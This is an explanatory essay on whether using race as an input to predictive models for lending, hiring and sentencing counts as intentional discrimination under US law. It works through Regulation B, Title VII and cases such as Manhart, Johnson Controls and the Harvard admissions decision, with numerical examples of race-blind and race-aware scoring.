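# Race as an Input to Predictive Models and the Law of Intentional Discrimination

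## Background: predictive models and two kinds of discrimination

A predictive model is a formula that estimates something unknown about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan, from facts already on record. *When Machines Discriminate*, Bains's report on AI and civil rights law, describes how organizations in the United States use such models to screen job applicants, judge borrowers, choose tenants, flag suspected benefits fraud and advise on bail. Including each person's race as an input can make the predictions more accurate, and sometimes fairer to a disadvantaged group, but US law may treat it as intentional discrimination even when nobody means any harm. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much the law allows people to use race when building a model and when scoring real applicants with it.

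### How a lender builds and uses a model

Suppose a bank keeps a spreadsheet of 10,000 past home loans, with one row for each borrower. The columns record income, debts, loan size, missed payments on earlier credit, zip code, race, and whether the borrower defaulted. The bank wants to predict whether new applicants will default, so default is the target. The columns it uses to make the prediction are the inputs.

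Even defining the outcome a model should predict requires a decision. A borrower might count as a defaulter after one missed payment, two, or a dozen. In the law review article *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the legal scholar Pauline Kim uses this example to show that model builders make value judgments before any computing starts.

Next the bank fits the model. It splits the rows at random into training data and test data, and picks a type of formula. A simple and common one, logistic regression, looks like this:

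score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁ × income + w₂ × debts + …))

The score falls between 0 and 1, and the bank treats it as a probability of default. Each w is a weight, unknown at the start. Software searches for the weights that give high scores to the borrowers in the training data who defaulted and low scores to those who repaid. The bank then runs the formula on the test data, which was not used in the fitting, to see how often its predictions are wrong. The procedure is the same for neural networks and other elaborate models, but they replace the weighted sum with something much harder to interpret.

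The bank enters a new applicant's figures and gets a score, say 0.07. It still needs a cutoff, the score above which it refuses a loan. If a repaid loan earns the bank $5,000 and a default costs it $45,000, the bank breaks even when the probability of default p satisfies 5,000 × (1 − p) = 45,000 × p, which gives p = 0.10. A bank that cared only about profit would therefore set its cutoff at 0.10. Applicants at 0.099 and 0.101 would get opposite decisions even though their risks are nearly identical.

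Training time is when the bank fits the model to past cases, and prediction time is when the model scores a new person. Much of the legal argument depends on that distinction.

This procedure can produce different models, with no single correct one. Kim cites research in which drawing a different random sample of training data, or removing one person from it, changed the predictions for some other people. Models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about a substantial number of individuals. A loan applicant rejected under one reasonable model might well have been approved under another.

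The bank has a race column because of federal law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers Regulation B, which implements the federal statute on credit discrimination. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, a lender must ask for race when someone applies for a loan to buy or refinance a main home, so that the government can check for discrimination. The applicant may decline, in which case the lender must note the person's race from appearance or surname as far as it can. For most other loans, the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids the lender from asking, with listed exceptions such as a self-test, in which a lender examines its own compliance.

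With the column in hand, the bank could use it at five points.

| Point | What the bank might do with the race column | Does the decision on a new applicant depend on that applicant's race? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the data | Count how many borrowers of each race the records cover, and look for errors that are commoner in one group | No |
| Fitting | Give extra weight to rows from a group with few records, or penalize weights that widen a racial gap | No, if the finished formula leaves race out |
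| Choosing among models | Take two equally accurate models and adopt the one with the smaller gap in approvals | No, though race influenced which formula everyone faces |
| Scoring | Enter race in the formula beside income and debts | Yes |
| Setting the cutoff | Refuse white applicants above 0.10 and Black applicants above 0.12 | Yes |

A race-aware model is one whose makers used information about race at any of these points. A model uses race as an input only if it receives a person's race when it scores that person. A model that does not is race-blind, whatever its makers did earlier. A model can therefore be both race-aware and race-blind, as when the bank compares two formulas by their racial gaps and neither formula contains race.

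### What the law counts as discrimination

Discrimination statutes list protected attributes, the personal characteristics on which a decision-maker may not base certain decisions, but the law does not treat them all alike. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may use age as a predictive variable in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that the system does not count old age against the applicant. The same rule bars lenders from using race in "any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants," with narrow exceptions.

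Disparate treatment, the statutory name for intentional discrimination, means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. The CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules* give the example of a lender that relaxes its credit standards for a white applicant but not for a similarly placed Black applicant, and state that such treatment is illegal whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate. Kim explains that the plaintiff in an employment case must tie a bad outcome to race by showing either that race was a motivating factor or that the outcome would have been different without it.

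Computer scientists often use "disparate treatment" more loosely, for any use of a protected attribute in a decision. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, object that the legal question is about motive, which an algorithm cannot have. The objection is sound, but the people who built the model or chose to rely on it do have motives, so the legal question becomes one about them.

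Disparate impact, the other kind of discrimination, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification, and it requires no proof of intent. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of an employer that requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall, which excludes far more women than men. The idea dates from Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), in which the Supreme Court struck down job criteria that screened out Black applicants and bore no significant relation to performance at work.

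A plaintiff cannot win a disparate-impact case with a statistical gap alone. The plaintiff must identify the specific practice and show that it causes a substantial difference. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would serve as well, such as providing step stools in the stockroom. Regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, generally set the threshold at a selection rate below 80 percent of the most successful group's, according to a 2025 description by the Congressional Research Service. A hiring model that advances 50 of every 100 white applicants and 35 of every 100 Black applicants has a ratio of 70 percent, which is below that threshold.

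In constitutional law, a racial classification is government action that sorts people by race, as when a state agency adds points to the grant applications of Black-owned firms. Courts subject racial classifications to strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling interest and that its means are narrowly tailored to that interest. A state that prefers Black-owned construction firms, for example, must produce evidence of discrimination against such firms in its own construction industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Equal Protection* (2023), the test is the same whether the government means to help or hurt a racial group, and it applies even where race is only one of several factors.

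Merely collecting data on race rarely raises a constitutional problem, because it does not confer a benefit or impose a burden. Unintended effects also do not trigger strict scrutiny. In Washington v. Davis (1976), the Supreme Court held that, without proof of a discriminatory purpose, a neutral law does not violate equal protection just because it burdens one race more than another.

### Which rule binds whom

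The rule that governs a model depends on who runs it and for what.

- The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment binds state and local government, and the Fifth Amendment puts the federal government under the same duty. It covers a city's model for choosing whom to inspect, but not a private bank's model for loans.
- Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 binds recipients of federal money and protects race, color and national origin. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact Fact Sheet* (2025) counts among them all public schools and many police departments, hospitals, housing authorities and transit agencies. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under Title VI over disparate impact.
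- Title VII of the same Act binds employers. It reaches disparate impact as well as disparate treatment, and Congress wrote the impact theory into the statute in 1991, though a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 called that part unconstitutional, as Bloomberg Government reported in *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).
- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act binds creditors, which the Justice Department's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2015) defines, in the words of the statute, to include anyone who regularly extends, renews or continues credit. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act reaches disparate impact. The CFPB long took the view that it does, and reversed itself in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published that April.
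- The Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, as HUD (2026), the federal housing department, describes it. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under this Act.

The rules overlap. The bank's home loans fall under both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, while its car loans fall under only the first. When the bank uses a model to hire its own staff, Title VII applies. If a state housing agency used the same spreadsheet, it would also have to satisfy the Equal Protection Clause and, if it received federal money, Title VI.

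### Two views of what the law is for

These rules reflect an old disagreement about what makes discrimination wrong. One view, which legal scholars call anticlassification, holds that sorting people by race is itself wrong, and that the law protects individuals, each of whom is entitled to a decision in which their race plays no part. The other view, antisubordination, holds that keeping a group in a lower position is the wrong, and that the law exists to break up racial hierarchy, if necessary by treating groups differently. *The American Civil Rights Tradition* (Balkin and Siegel 2003) contrasts the two views.

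The choice between the two theories hardly mattered in the central cases of the civil rights era. Driver (2024) observes that segregated schools both classified students by race and subordinated Black students by suggesting that they were inferior, so segregation was wrong under either theory. A bank that put race into its formula to refuse more Black applicants would also be wrong under both.

The views conflict when including race would make the model more accurate. Suppose the bank looks at Black borrowers in its test data whom the model scored at 0.12, and finds that only 9 in 100 of them defaulted. At a cutoff of 0.10 the bank would refuse all such applicants, although their actual default rate is below the cutoff. It could correct the error by adding race to the model. Someone who holds the anticlassification view will object that a Black and a white applicant with the same finances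 now get different scores because of race, and will give little weight to the gain in accuracy. An antisubordination theorist will see that the bank has stopped refusing creditworthy people from a group with a long history of exclusion, and may well think that the bank did wrong before it made the correction.

The two views also disagree about models that don't use race. If the bank deletes the race column and Black applicants still get far fewer loans, the formula is acceptable under the anticlassification view because it doesn't sort anyone by race. Under the antisubordination view, deleting the column resolves very little because Black people as a group are no better off.

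Choosing among equally accurate models is a harder case. The bank applies the same formula to every applicant, which should satisfy an opponent of classification, but it chose that formula partly with race in mind. People who share the anticlassification view could disagree about whether the uniform rule or the racial motive matters more. Neither side objects much to checking the data.

Present law does not wholly follow either anticlassification or antisubordination. Strict scrutiny of every racial classification, helpful or harmful, leans toward anticlassification. So does a point Xiang and Raji make to computer scientists, that the statutes protect white people too and white plaintiffs brought many of the landmark cases. Disparate impact is closer to antisubordination, though some lawyers defend it as a way of detecting hidden intent, which supporters of either theory could accept. Siegel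 (2011) argues in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization* that the swing Justices of the Supreme Court often followed neither theory and voted instead out of concern about social divisiveness.

### Why deleting the column does not settle the matter

If a bank removed race from its data, the racial gap in its decisions would largely remain, because other variables, such as zip code, carry some of the same information. A variable that stands in for race, alone or in combination with others, is called a proxy. Kim reports that researchers on algorithmic fairness agree that blinding a model to race will not prevent bias, though they disagree about almost everything else, including what fairness means. Without data on race, the bank would also be unable to measure the gap.

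A home lender must keep data on applicants' race, but it may not be lawful to use that data to narrow a model's racial gap. Regulation B prohibits race as an input to a credit score, but its wording leaves unclear whether a lender "considers" race when it only compares finished models. Kim asks whether model builders who take race into account to prevent bias against Black people have discriminated against white people. Some researchers have assumed that they have. Kim thinks the analysis should not start from that assumption, and that the answer depends on when and how the builders used race.

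## Why an explicit use of race counts as intentional without any ill will

Including race in the finished formula is the riskiest way a bank could use its race data. Lawyers who call this intentional discrimination, even when the bank wants to lend more to Black applicants, argue in five steps. They rely on cases about battery manufacturing, pensions, university admissions and a state employee's promotion. None of these cases involved a modern predictive model, so part of the dispute is whether their reasoning applies to such models.

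### 1. A rule that names a protected attribute is disparate treatment, whatever its motive

The battery maker Johnson Controls excluded women from some jobs for a reason few people would call hostile. Batteries contain lead, which can harm a fetus. From 1977 the company warned women about the risk and let them decide whether to take it. Eight employees then became pregnant while their blood lead exceeded 30 micrograms per deciliter, which appeared to be the federal workplace safety agency's critical level for workers planning a family. In 1982 the company barred women from lead-exposed jobs unless they had medical proof that they could not bear children. One plaintiff, Mary Craig, chose sterilization to keep her job. Another, a 50-year-old divorcee named Elsie Nason, lost pay when the company transferred her.

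A federal appeals court upheld the policy by 7 votes to 4. Because the aim was to protect children, the majority treated the rule as a neutral one that happened to affect women, and let the company defend it as a business necessity. The Supreme Court reversed. Blackmun (1991), in *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls, Inc.*, wrote that whether a rule explicitly discriminates "does not depend on why the employer discriminates" but on the rule's terms. The policy let fertile men, but not fertile women, choose whether to run the risk. The company's only defense was to prove that sex was a "bona fide occupational qualification," a trait the job itself requires. That defense failed because fertile women made batteries as well as anyone else.

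A plaintiff who can point to the protected attribute in the text of a rule does not have to show that the people who wrote it felt any ill will.

### 2. A true group average is no defense

Johnson Controls might have lost because its rule was crude, since most of the women it excluded were never going to have a child exposed to lead. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had better statistics for its rule. Women live longer than men on average, so their pensions cost more on average. Based on mortality tables and its own records, the department required its 2,000 female employees to pay 14.84 percent more into the pension fund than comparable men, which reduced the women's take-home pay.

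In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that women live longer than men on average but still ruled against the department for requiring larger pension contributions from women. Title VII forbids discrimination against "any individual," and many women die earlier than the average man. Those women took home less pay and got nothing back for it in retirement. Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, held that "even a true generalization about the class" did not justify disqualifying someone it did not fit. The department objected that men would otherwise subsidize women. Stevens answered that lower-risk members of group insurance always subsidize higher-risk ones (for example, the healthy subsidize the sick), and that only habit makes one subsidy seem less fair than another.

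Stevens also wrote that actuaries could undoubtedly find racial differences in life expectancy, but that a statute meant to make race irrelevant to employment could not permit lower take-home pay on that ground.

Chief Justice Burger dissented on this point with an argument that defenders of race-aware prediction could borrow. Many causes affect how long a person lives, and an employer cannot measure most of them. Burger thought that using sex accounted for the unmeasured causes. A statistician might similarly defend including race in a bank's model as a stand-in for facts about applicants that the bank cannot observe. The argument is statistically sound, but the majority rejected it.

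Five years later, in Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris (1983), Arizona tried a different defense. Its employees could defer part of their wages and later buy an annuity, a monthly payment for life, from companies the state had selected. Every company paid women less per month than men who had saved the same amount. Nathalie Norris sued on behalf of the women in the plan. The state argued that men and women got equal value because women would collect for longer. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court replied that the annuities had equal value only if sex was used to predict how long each person would live, which Manhart had forbidden. The companies' tables distinguished people of the same age only by sex, not by smoking, drinking, weight or medical history.

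A mortality table is a predictive model with few inputs, so Manhart and Norris are the closest of the cases to a dispute over a model that uses race. In both, the Court ruled against the use of sex even though it made the predictions more accurate. But sex was the only factor behind the 14.84 percent difference in contributions in Manhart, so an employer might argue that a formula with forty inputs does treat people as individuals, even if race is one of them.

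### 3. Race need be only one factor, and employers have no occupational defense for it

Congress mostly closed that opening for employers in 1991 by amending Title VII. An employee can now prove a violation by showing that race was "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it. An employer therefore cannot defend using race as an input by pointing to the model's thirty-nine other inputs.

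An employer cannot defend its use of race by arguing that the job requires a certain race. For the defense that Johnson Controls tried and failed to use, the U.S. Code lists "religion, sex, or national origin," but not race. Rutherglen concludes in *Sex Discrimination* that the defense does not permit classification by race. The 1991 amendments also provide that business necessity is no defense to intentional discrimination.

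In Ferrill v. Parker Group (1999), a federal appeals court held that assigning work by race was intentional discrimination, even though the company had a commercial reason and bore nobody any ill will. The company, a telemarketer, was making get-out-the-vote calls for Alabama candidates. It had Black employees call Black voters and white employees call white voters, with different scripts and in separate rooms, because it expected voters to respond better to callers of their own race. Shirley Ferrill had sued under an older statute on racial discrimination in contracts, but the court looked to Title VII's defenses and found none for race. It struck out the punitive damages because the company had not acted with malice.

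### 4. Good purposes do not lower the test, and majority plaintiffs face the same one

Recent decisions weigh against treating the lender's race column differently from the rules in Manhart and Johnson Controls, even though the column would help Black applicants and those rules hurt women.

Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023) concerned Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which both considered race in admissions to enroll diverse classes. Harvard did so at several stages. In the last, the committee trimmed a list of tentative admissions that showed four facts about each applicant: legacy status, recruited athlete status, financial aid eligibility, and race. The challengers did not have to show that admissions officers disliked Asian American or white applicants for the Court to apply strict scrutiny. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, held both programs unlawful.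 He found that aims such as training future leaders were worthy but too vague for a court to measure, that the programs had no end point, and that, because places are limited, a preference for some applicants counted against others. Harvard is private but takes federal money, so the Court judged its program under Title VI by the constitutional standard.

Roberts added that a university may still consider an applicant's own account of how race has affected their life, provided that it treats the applicant as an individual. A race column, by contrast, records the category and nothing about the person's experience. Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which had three votes, took the antisubordination view that a racially unequal society will stay unequal if its institutions ignore race.

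The majority also wrote that, outside higher education, the Court's precedents had recognized only two interests strong enough to justify government action based on race. One is remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, which has its own demanding conditions. The other is preventing imminent danger to life in prisons, such as a race riot. Predictive accuracy is not one of these interests, so a state agency that wanted to put race in a model would have to persuade the courts to recognize accuracy as a third, or show that it served one of the two.

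*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) held that Title VII sets the same standard for majority-group plaintiffs as for everyone else, much as the Harvard case held that good intentions do not change the standard for racial classifications. According to HR Dive, Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said the department passed her over for promotion in favor of a lesbian woman, then demoted her and gave her old job to a gay man. Her claim failed in the appeals court because that court required majority-group plaintiffs to produce extra evidence of "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. All nine Justices rejected the requirement. Justice Jackson reasoned, from the same word that decided *Manhart*, that a statute protecting any "individual" does not let courts ask more of some individuals than of others.

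The reach of Ames is open to argument. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), reads the decision as reaffirming a colorblind, anticlassification view of equal protection. That is a broad conclusion to draw from an opinion that, as the comment notes, rested solely on Title VII's text and the Court's Title VII precedents. The Justices sent the case back without deciding whether the department had discriminated. The narrow holding is enough for the lender's purposes, because under it a white plaintiff who can point to a race column has no additional burden to meet.

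### 5. Credit rules keep race out of scoring systems expressly

For loans, a lawyer can reach the same result without any of these cases. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has covered race since 1976, and Regulation B, which implements it, contains two separate bans. The first keeps race out of any system for evaluating creditworthiness, which would be enough to rule out a scoring formula that uses it. The second, in the CFPB's *Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, forbids a lender to consider race "in any aspect of a credit transaction," and extends this to an applicant's decision not to state it. A lender therefore could not lawfully add a column marking which applicants left race blank, though data scientists often handle missing answers this way.

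The CFPB's 2026 amendment left both bans in place but removed liability for unintended effects. A neutral variable now violates the regulation only if it functions as a proxy that someone designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on a protected basis. The word "advantaging" covers a proxy that a lender picks to help a disadvantaged group. As a result, a bank that uses zip codes for ordinary business reasons, and so refuses more Black applicants, does not violate the amended regulation, while a bank that adds race to correct the error does.

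The amendment took effect on July 21, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the fair-housing groups and two analytics firms that sued over it in May did not ask the court to suspend it during the case, and that written arguments will run until January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second suit, filed in October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association. Both suits challenge the loss of disparate-impact liability, the looser rule on discouraging applicants, and the new limits on special purpose credit programs. Lenders set up these programs for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, and the programs are the main exception under which a lender may consider a protected attribute. A win in either suit would not put race into an ordinary credit score.

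### The steps applied to the lender's formula

The race-blind formula scores the applicants in the earlier example at 0.12, although only 9 in 100 Black borrowers like them defaulted. Suppose these applicants all have the same finances, a quarter of them are Black, and 13 in 100 white borrowers like them defaulted. The bank adds a race column and refits the formula. The software gives the column a weight of −0.41 for Black applicants, and the other inputs add up to −1.90 for everyone in the group. A white applicant's score is 1 / (1 + e^1.90), or about 0.13, and a Black applicant's is 1 / (1 + e^2.31), or about 0.09.

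| Same finances, cutoff 0.10 | Race-blind formula | Formula with a race column |
|---|---|---|
| White applicant | 0.12, refused | 0.13, refused |
| Black applicant | 0.12, refused | 0.09, approved |

A refused white applicant needs very little evidence, because race is in the formula, its weight is recorded, and anyone with access can run the same application twice with only that entry changed. Courts apply almost the same test to human decisions. In Manhart, the test was whether the employer had treated a person in a way that would have been different but for that person's sex. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), Justice Gorsuch described the method as to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." A formula can be tested this way in a second, but a human loan officer cannot, because the officer can't meet the same applicant again as a person of another race.

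Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979) shows how hard it is to prove discriminatory purpose when a law does not expressly classify people by a protected trait. Helen Feeney scored well on civil service exams but kept losing jobs to men with lower scores, because state law put every qualifying veteran ahead of every nonveteran. More than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men. She lost in the Supreme Court since she could not show that legislators had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, and not merely "in spite of" it. But the Court left plaintiffs another route when a law expressly classifies by race. As *Beyond Intent*, a Harvard Law Review note on risk-assessment algorithms, explains, such a law is presumptively invalid whatever its makers say about their motives. A plaintiff challenging a model that uses race as an input therefore does not have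 to prove purpose, a burden that the note calls practically insurmountable.

The advantage depends on seeing the model. Many models are trade secrets, and an applicant who does not know that race is an input has no reason to demand the formula. A neural network has no single weight for race, but the double run works just as well on it.

The bank can reply that the white applicant in the table would have been refused anyway, because the race-blind formula gave 0.12, which is also above the cutoff. Whether race disadvantaged this applicant depends on the comparison. The result is the same as under the race-blind formula, but a Black applicant with the same finances would have received the loan. Manhart favors the comparison with the Black applicant. If the department had charged everyone one rate, and pay had been equal, the women would have saved only about 12.4 of their extra 14.84 points,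 because the men's rate would have gone up. The Court did not dwell on this and compared each woman with a man.

### Whose intent counts

Xiang and Raji object to calling every use of a protected attribute disparate treatment, because a formula has no intent. They say researchers have taken that definition as a reason to avoid bias-correction methods that need the attribute, and they think it unclear whether the concept applies to the non-human parts of a system. *Beyond Intent* considers the people whose intent might count instead. A judge who reads a risk score did not choose its factors. The designers of a complex system chose the data and the goal, but may be unable to explain how the system reached a particular result.

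This objection is strong when a race-blind model is treated as intentional discrimination because it found proxies that nobody asked for. It is much weaker when the model has a race column, because somebody put the column there or decided to use a model that had one, and Johnson Controls requires no more purpose than that. It also does not help the defendant that software set the weight at −0.41. Nobody at the Los Angeles pension fund chose the 14.84 percent figure either. It came from mortality data, and the department was liable because it applied the figure to women.

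Buying a model from someone else does little to protect an employer from liability. Arizona did not calculate its employees' annuities, and it pointed out that every insurer on the market used separate tables for men and women. The U.S. Supreme Court still held the state responsible because it had chosen the insurers and contracted with them. An employer that could find no insurer willing to treat women equally would have to provide the benefit itself or not offer it. By the same reasoning, an employer is responsible for a vendor's hiring score that includes race.

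The question is harder if a vendor feeds hundreds of columns into a model automatically and nobody at the bank or the vendor notices that race is among them. In Raytheon Co. v. Hernandez (2003), a disability case, the Court observed that a manager who did not know of an applicant's disability could not have refused to hire because of it. A bank could make the same argument about a column nobody knew was there. It might win on intent in an employment or housing case, but the argument would no longer work once someone discovered the column. Regulation B, however, bans considering race, and a lender would have trouble explaining that its scoring system had not done so.

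### Accuracy as an excuse in criminal sentencing

The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted sex, a protected attribute, as an input because it made predictions more accurate. Police had linked Eric Loomis to a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that someone will commit another crime. It rated Loomis high risk. The judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the tool violated due process, partly because it considered his sex and partly because the company would not disclose how it weighed its factors.

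In State v. Loomis (2016), the court rejected a challenge to the use of sex in a risk assessment tool. Men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both, and in particular would overstate the risk for women. *Beyond Intent* reports that the court accepted the goal of promoting accuracy as a sufficient neutral explanation and found too little evidence that the sentencing judge had relied on sex. The decision seems to conflict with Manhart, where the accuracy of the average was no excuse, but Manhart applied Title VII, which does not govern sentencing, and Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim.

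If he had brought one, the courts would have applied a less demanding test than they apply to race, which COMPAS does not take as an input. A state that classifies people by sex must show that the classification is substantially related to an important objective. Accurate statistics can fail to meet even this test. Oklahoma once let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. It defended the rule with figures showing that police had arrested 2 percent of young men for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of young women. In Craig v. Boren (1976), the Supreme Court found the link too weak, since a rule aimed at 2 percent of young men burdened all of them.

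The Supreme Court has dealt with race as a predictor of violence once in recent years, in Buck v. Davis (2017). A Texas jury had convicted Duane Buck of two murders and could sentence him to death only if it unanimously found that he was likely to be violent again. His own lawyer called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, who thought on balance that Buck probably would not be. But Quijano's report listed race among the statistical factors: "Black: Increased probability." The prosecutor had Quijano repeat the point on cross-examination, and the jury sentenced Buck to death.

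The Court ruled for Buck, 6 to 2. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that it would be "patently unconstitutional" for a state to argue that a defendant is likely to be dangerous because of his race, and that the law punishes people for what they do, not who they are. But the Court held only that Buck's lawyer was incompetent in presenting such evidence, that there was a reasonable chance it had affected the sentence, and that a court should reopen the case. The Justices did not rule on an equal protection claim or ask whether Quijano's statistic was correct, and they had no occasion to consider a formula in which race lowers a Black defendant's score. Quijano had also told the jury that being male raised the risk, but the Court objected only to his testimony about race.

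### Whether a tiny weight matters

Texas also argued in Buck that race had come up only twice in the expert's evidence, too little to make a difference. Roberts replied that "some toxins can be deadly in small doses." A jury may remember one striking remark and forget the rest, so his reply applies less well to a formula, where a small weight has a small effect that can be calculated.

In the bank example, with a weight of −0.41, white applicants with scores between 0.10 and about 0.143 are refused but would have got the loan had the bank recorded them as Black. Suppose there are 500 of them, spread evenly over that range. A weight of −0.01 would shrink the range to between 0.10 and 0.1009, and the 500 to about ten. The effect of race on those ten would be no smaller, since each would still be refused a loan because of it.

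For everyone else, the formula used race but race did not change the outcome. The lender still violated Regulation B, which has no exception for small weights. Under Title VII, an employer whose hiring model includes race may be liable to a rejected applicant even if race did not change the result, because it can still have been a motivating factor. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can order the practice to stop and make the employer pay the applicant's legal fees, but it cannot award damages or order the employer to hire the applicant. A formula makes that defense unusually easy to prove for each applicant.

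In university admissions, giving race a weight nobody could measure was once legally safer than giving it a small, explicit one. In Gratz v. Bollinger (2003), the Court struck down a University of Michigan system that gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed admission. The same day, it let Michigan's law school keep considering race as one factor among many, without assigning it a number. Xiang and Raji pointed out in 2019 that precedents like these would push model builders to hide how they use race or not use it at all. The Harvard decision removed most of the advantage of leaving the weight vague. The universities in that case said that race did not count against anyone because it decided few cases, but also that their classes would change markedly without it. Roberts noted that the two claims could not both be true. A bank that defends using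 race in a model by saying its weight is negligible has the same problem, because it will then have to explain why it wants to include race.

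## What a race input changes in the predictions

The bank's race-blind score of 0.12 was an average of two default rates, 9 in 100 for Black borrowers and 13 in 100 for white borrowers. A quarter of the applicants were Black, so the average was ¼ × 9 + ¾ × 13 = 12 in 100. Every race-blind prediction is an average of this kind. Adding race to a model can help or hurt a minority because it replaces the average with each group's own rate.

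### A race-blind prediction is a weighted average

Write Y for the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), x for all the inputs except race, and a for a racial group. Then

E[Y | x] = Σₐ P(a | x) × E[Y | x, a]

E[Y | x] is the average outcome among everyone with the same inputs x, which is what a good race-blind model estimates. E[Y | x, a] is the average among members of group a with those inputs, and P(a | x) is the group's share of the people with those inputs. By the law of iterated expectations, E[Y | x] is the average of the groups' E[Y | x, a], weighted by P(a | x). The law holds for any characteristic, not only race. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) derives a version for colleges, in which a school that cannot see an applicant's group makes an estimate that is a mixture of those it would have made for each group.

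Suppose 1,000 people with the same test score apply to a training program, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The program admits anyone whose predicted chance of success is at least 70 percent.

| | Group A succeeds | Group B succeeds | Race-blind prediction | Race-blind program | Race-aware program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B does better than its scores suggest | 65% | 80% | 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 80 = 68% | Refuses all 1,000 | Admits only group B |
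| Group B does worse than its scores suggest | 75% | 60% | 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 60 = 72% | Admits all 1,000 | Admits only group A |

When group B does better than its scores suggest, 160 of its 200 members would succeed, and the race-blind program rejects all of them. A program with a race column admits them, along with the 40 who would fail. When group B does worse than its scores suggest, the program with a race column rejects the whole group, including the 120 members who would have succeeded. In both cases, that program treats people with equal scores differently because of their race.

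The program gains the same amount from adding race whether group B outperforms or underperforms its scores. Suppose the program gains 3 from each success and loses 7 from each failure, so it breaks even at a 70 percent success rate. Adding race raises its total from 0 to 200 in the first case and from 200 to 400 in the second. An institution that cares only about accuracy therefore has as much reason to use race against a minority as in its favor.

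The race-blind program's decisions also depend on more than each applicant's own record. If group B made up 400 of the 1,000 instead of 200, and still succeeded at 80 percent, the average success rate would be 71 percent and the program would admit everyone, even though the only change was in who else had the same score. Someone who holds the anticlassification view can correctly reply that the program still applies one number to everybody, but that number depends on the racial makeup of the pool.

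A race-blind prediction has a larger error for the smaller group. When the true success rates are 65 percent for group A and 80 percent for group B, the race-blind prediction of 68 percent is off by 3 points for A and 12 for B. But there is also less data for estimating the smaller group's rate separately. If the training data included only 20 members of group B, their observed success rate would typically be off by about 9 points, and a race-aware model could easily fit a difference that was mostly chance.

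### How a model recovers race from other inputs

A model with enough other inputs can come close to the group predictions without a race column, because the weights P(a | x) change with x. Suppose group B makes up a fifth of applicants. Four entries on the form, such as a neighborhood or a type of previous lender, are each three times as common in group B as in group A, and within each group they are independent of one another. Among applicants with one of these entries, group B's share is 43 percent. It is 69 percent among those with two, 87 percent among those with three, and 95 percent among those with all four.

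No single entry identifies anyone's race, but the four together can indicate it closely. If group B has a success rate of 80 percent and group A has a rate of 65 percent, a race-blind model that receives these entries will predict about 79 percent for anyone who has all four, even if the entries are related to success only through their link to race. That includes members of group A, for whom 65 percent would be right. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, call this kind of reconstruction "ubiquitous" when a model has very many inputs and a complex formula.

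Race is hard to remove from police reports. Under a 2022 California law, prosecutors must base their first decision about whether to charge someone on a report with race, names and skin color blacked out. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested how much information about race remains. They had a language model score the clues in 1,445 reports from 36 states, then fitted regressions to predict whether the arrested person was white. They measured how often a regression rated a non-white arrestee as more likely to be non-white than a white arrestee from the same county, where random guessing would score 0.5.

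| Information left in the report | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.821 |
| After the redaction California requires | 0.702 |
| After also removing locations, hair and eye color | 0.627 |
| Only basics such as the alleged offense and the county's demographics | 0.529 |

The researchers have an interest in the comparison because the additional redactions come from their own software, which prosecutors used on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The figures also measure what software can infer, and an experienced prosecutor may do better or worse. Even so, most of the signal that remained after the legally required minimum of redaction came from details that a charging rule would not ordinarily treat as racial, and some of those details, such as a victim's quoted words, are evidence that a prosecutor needs.

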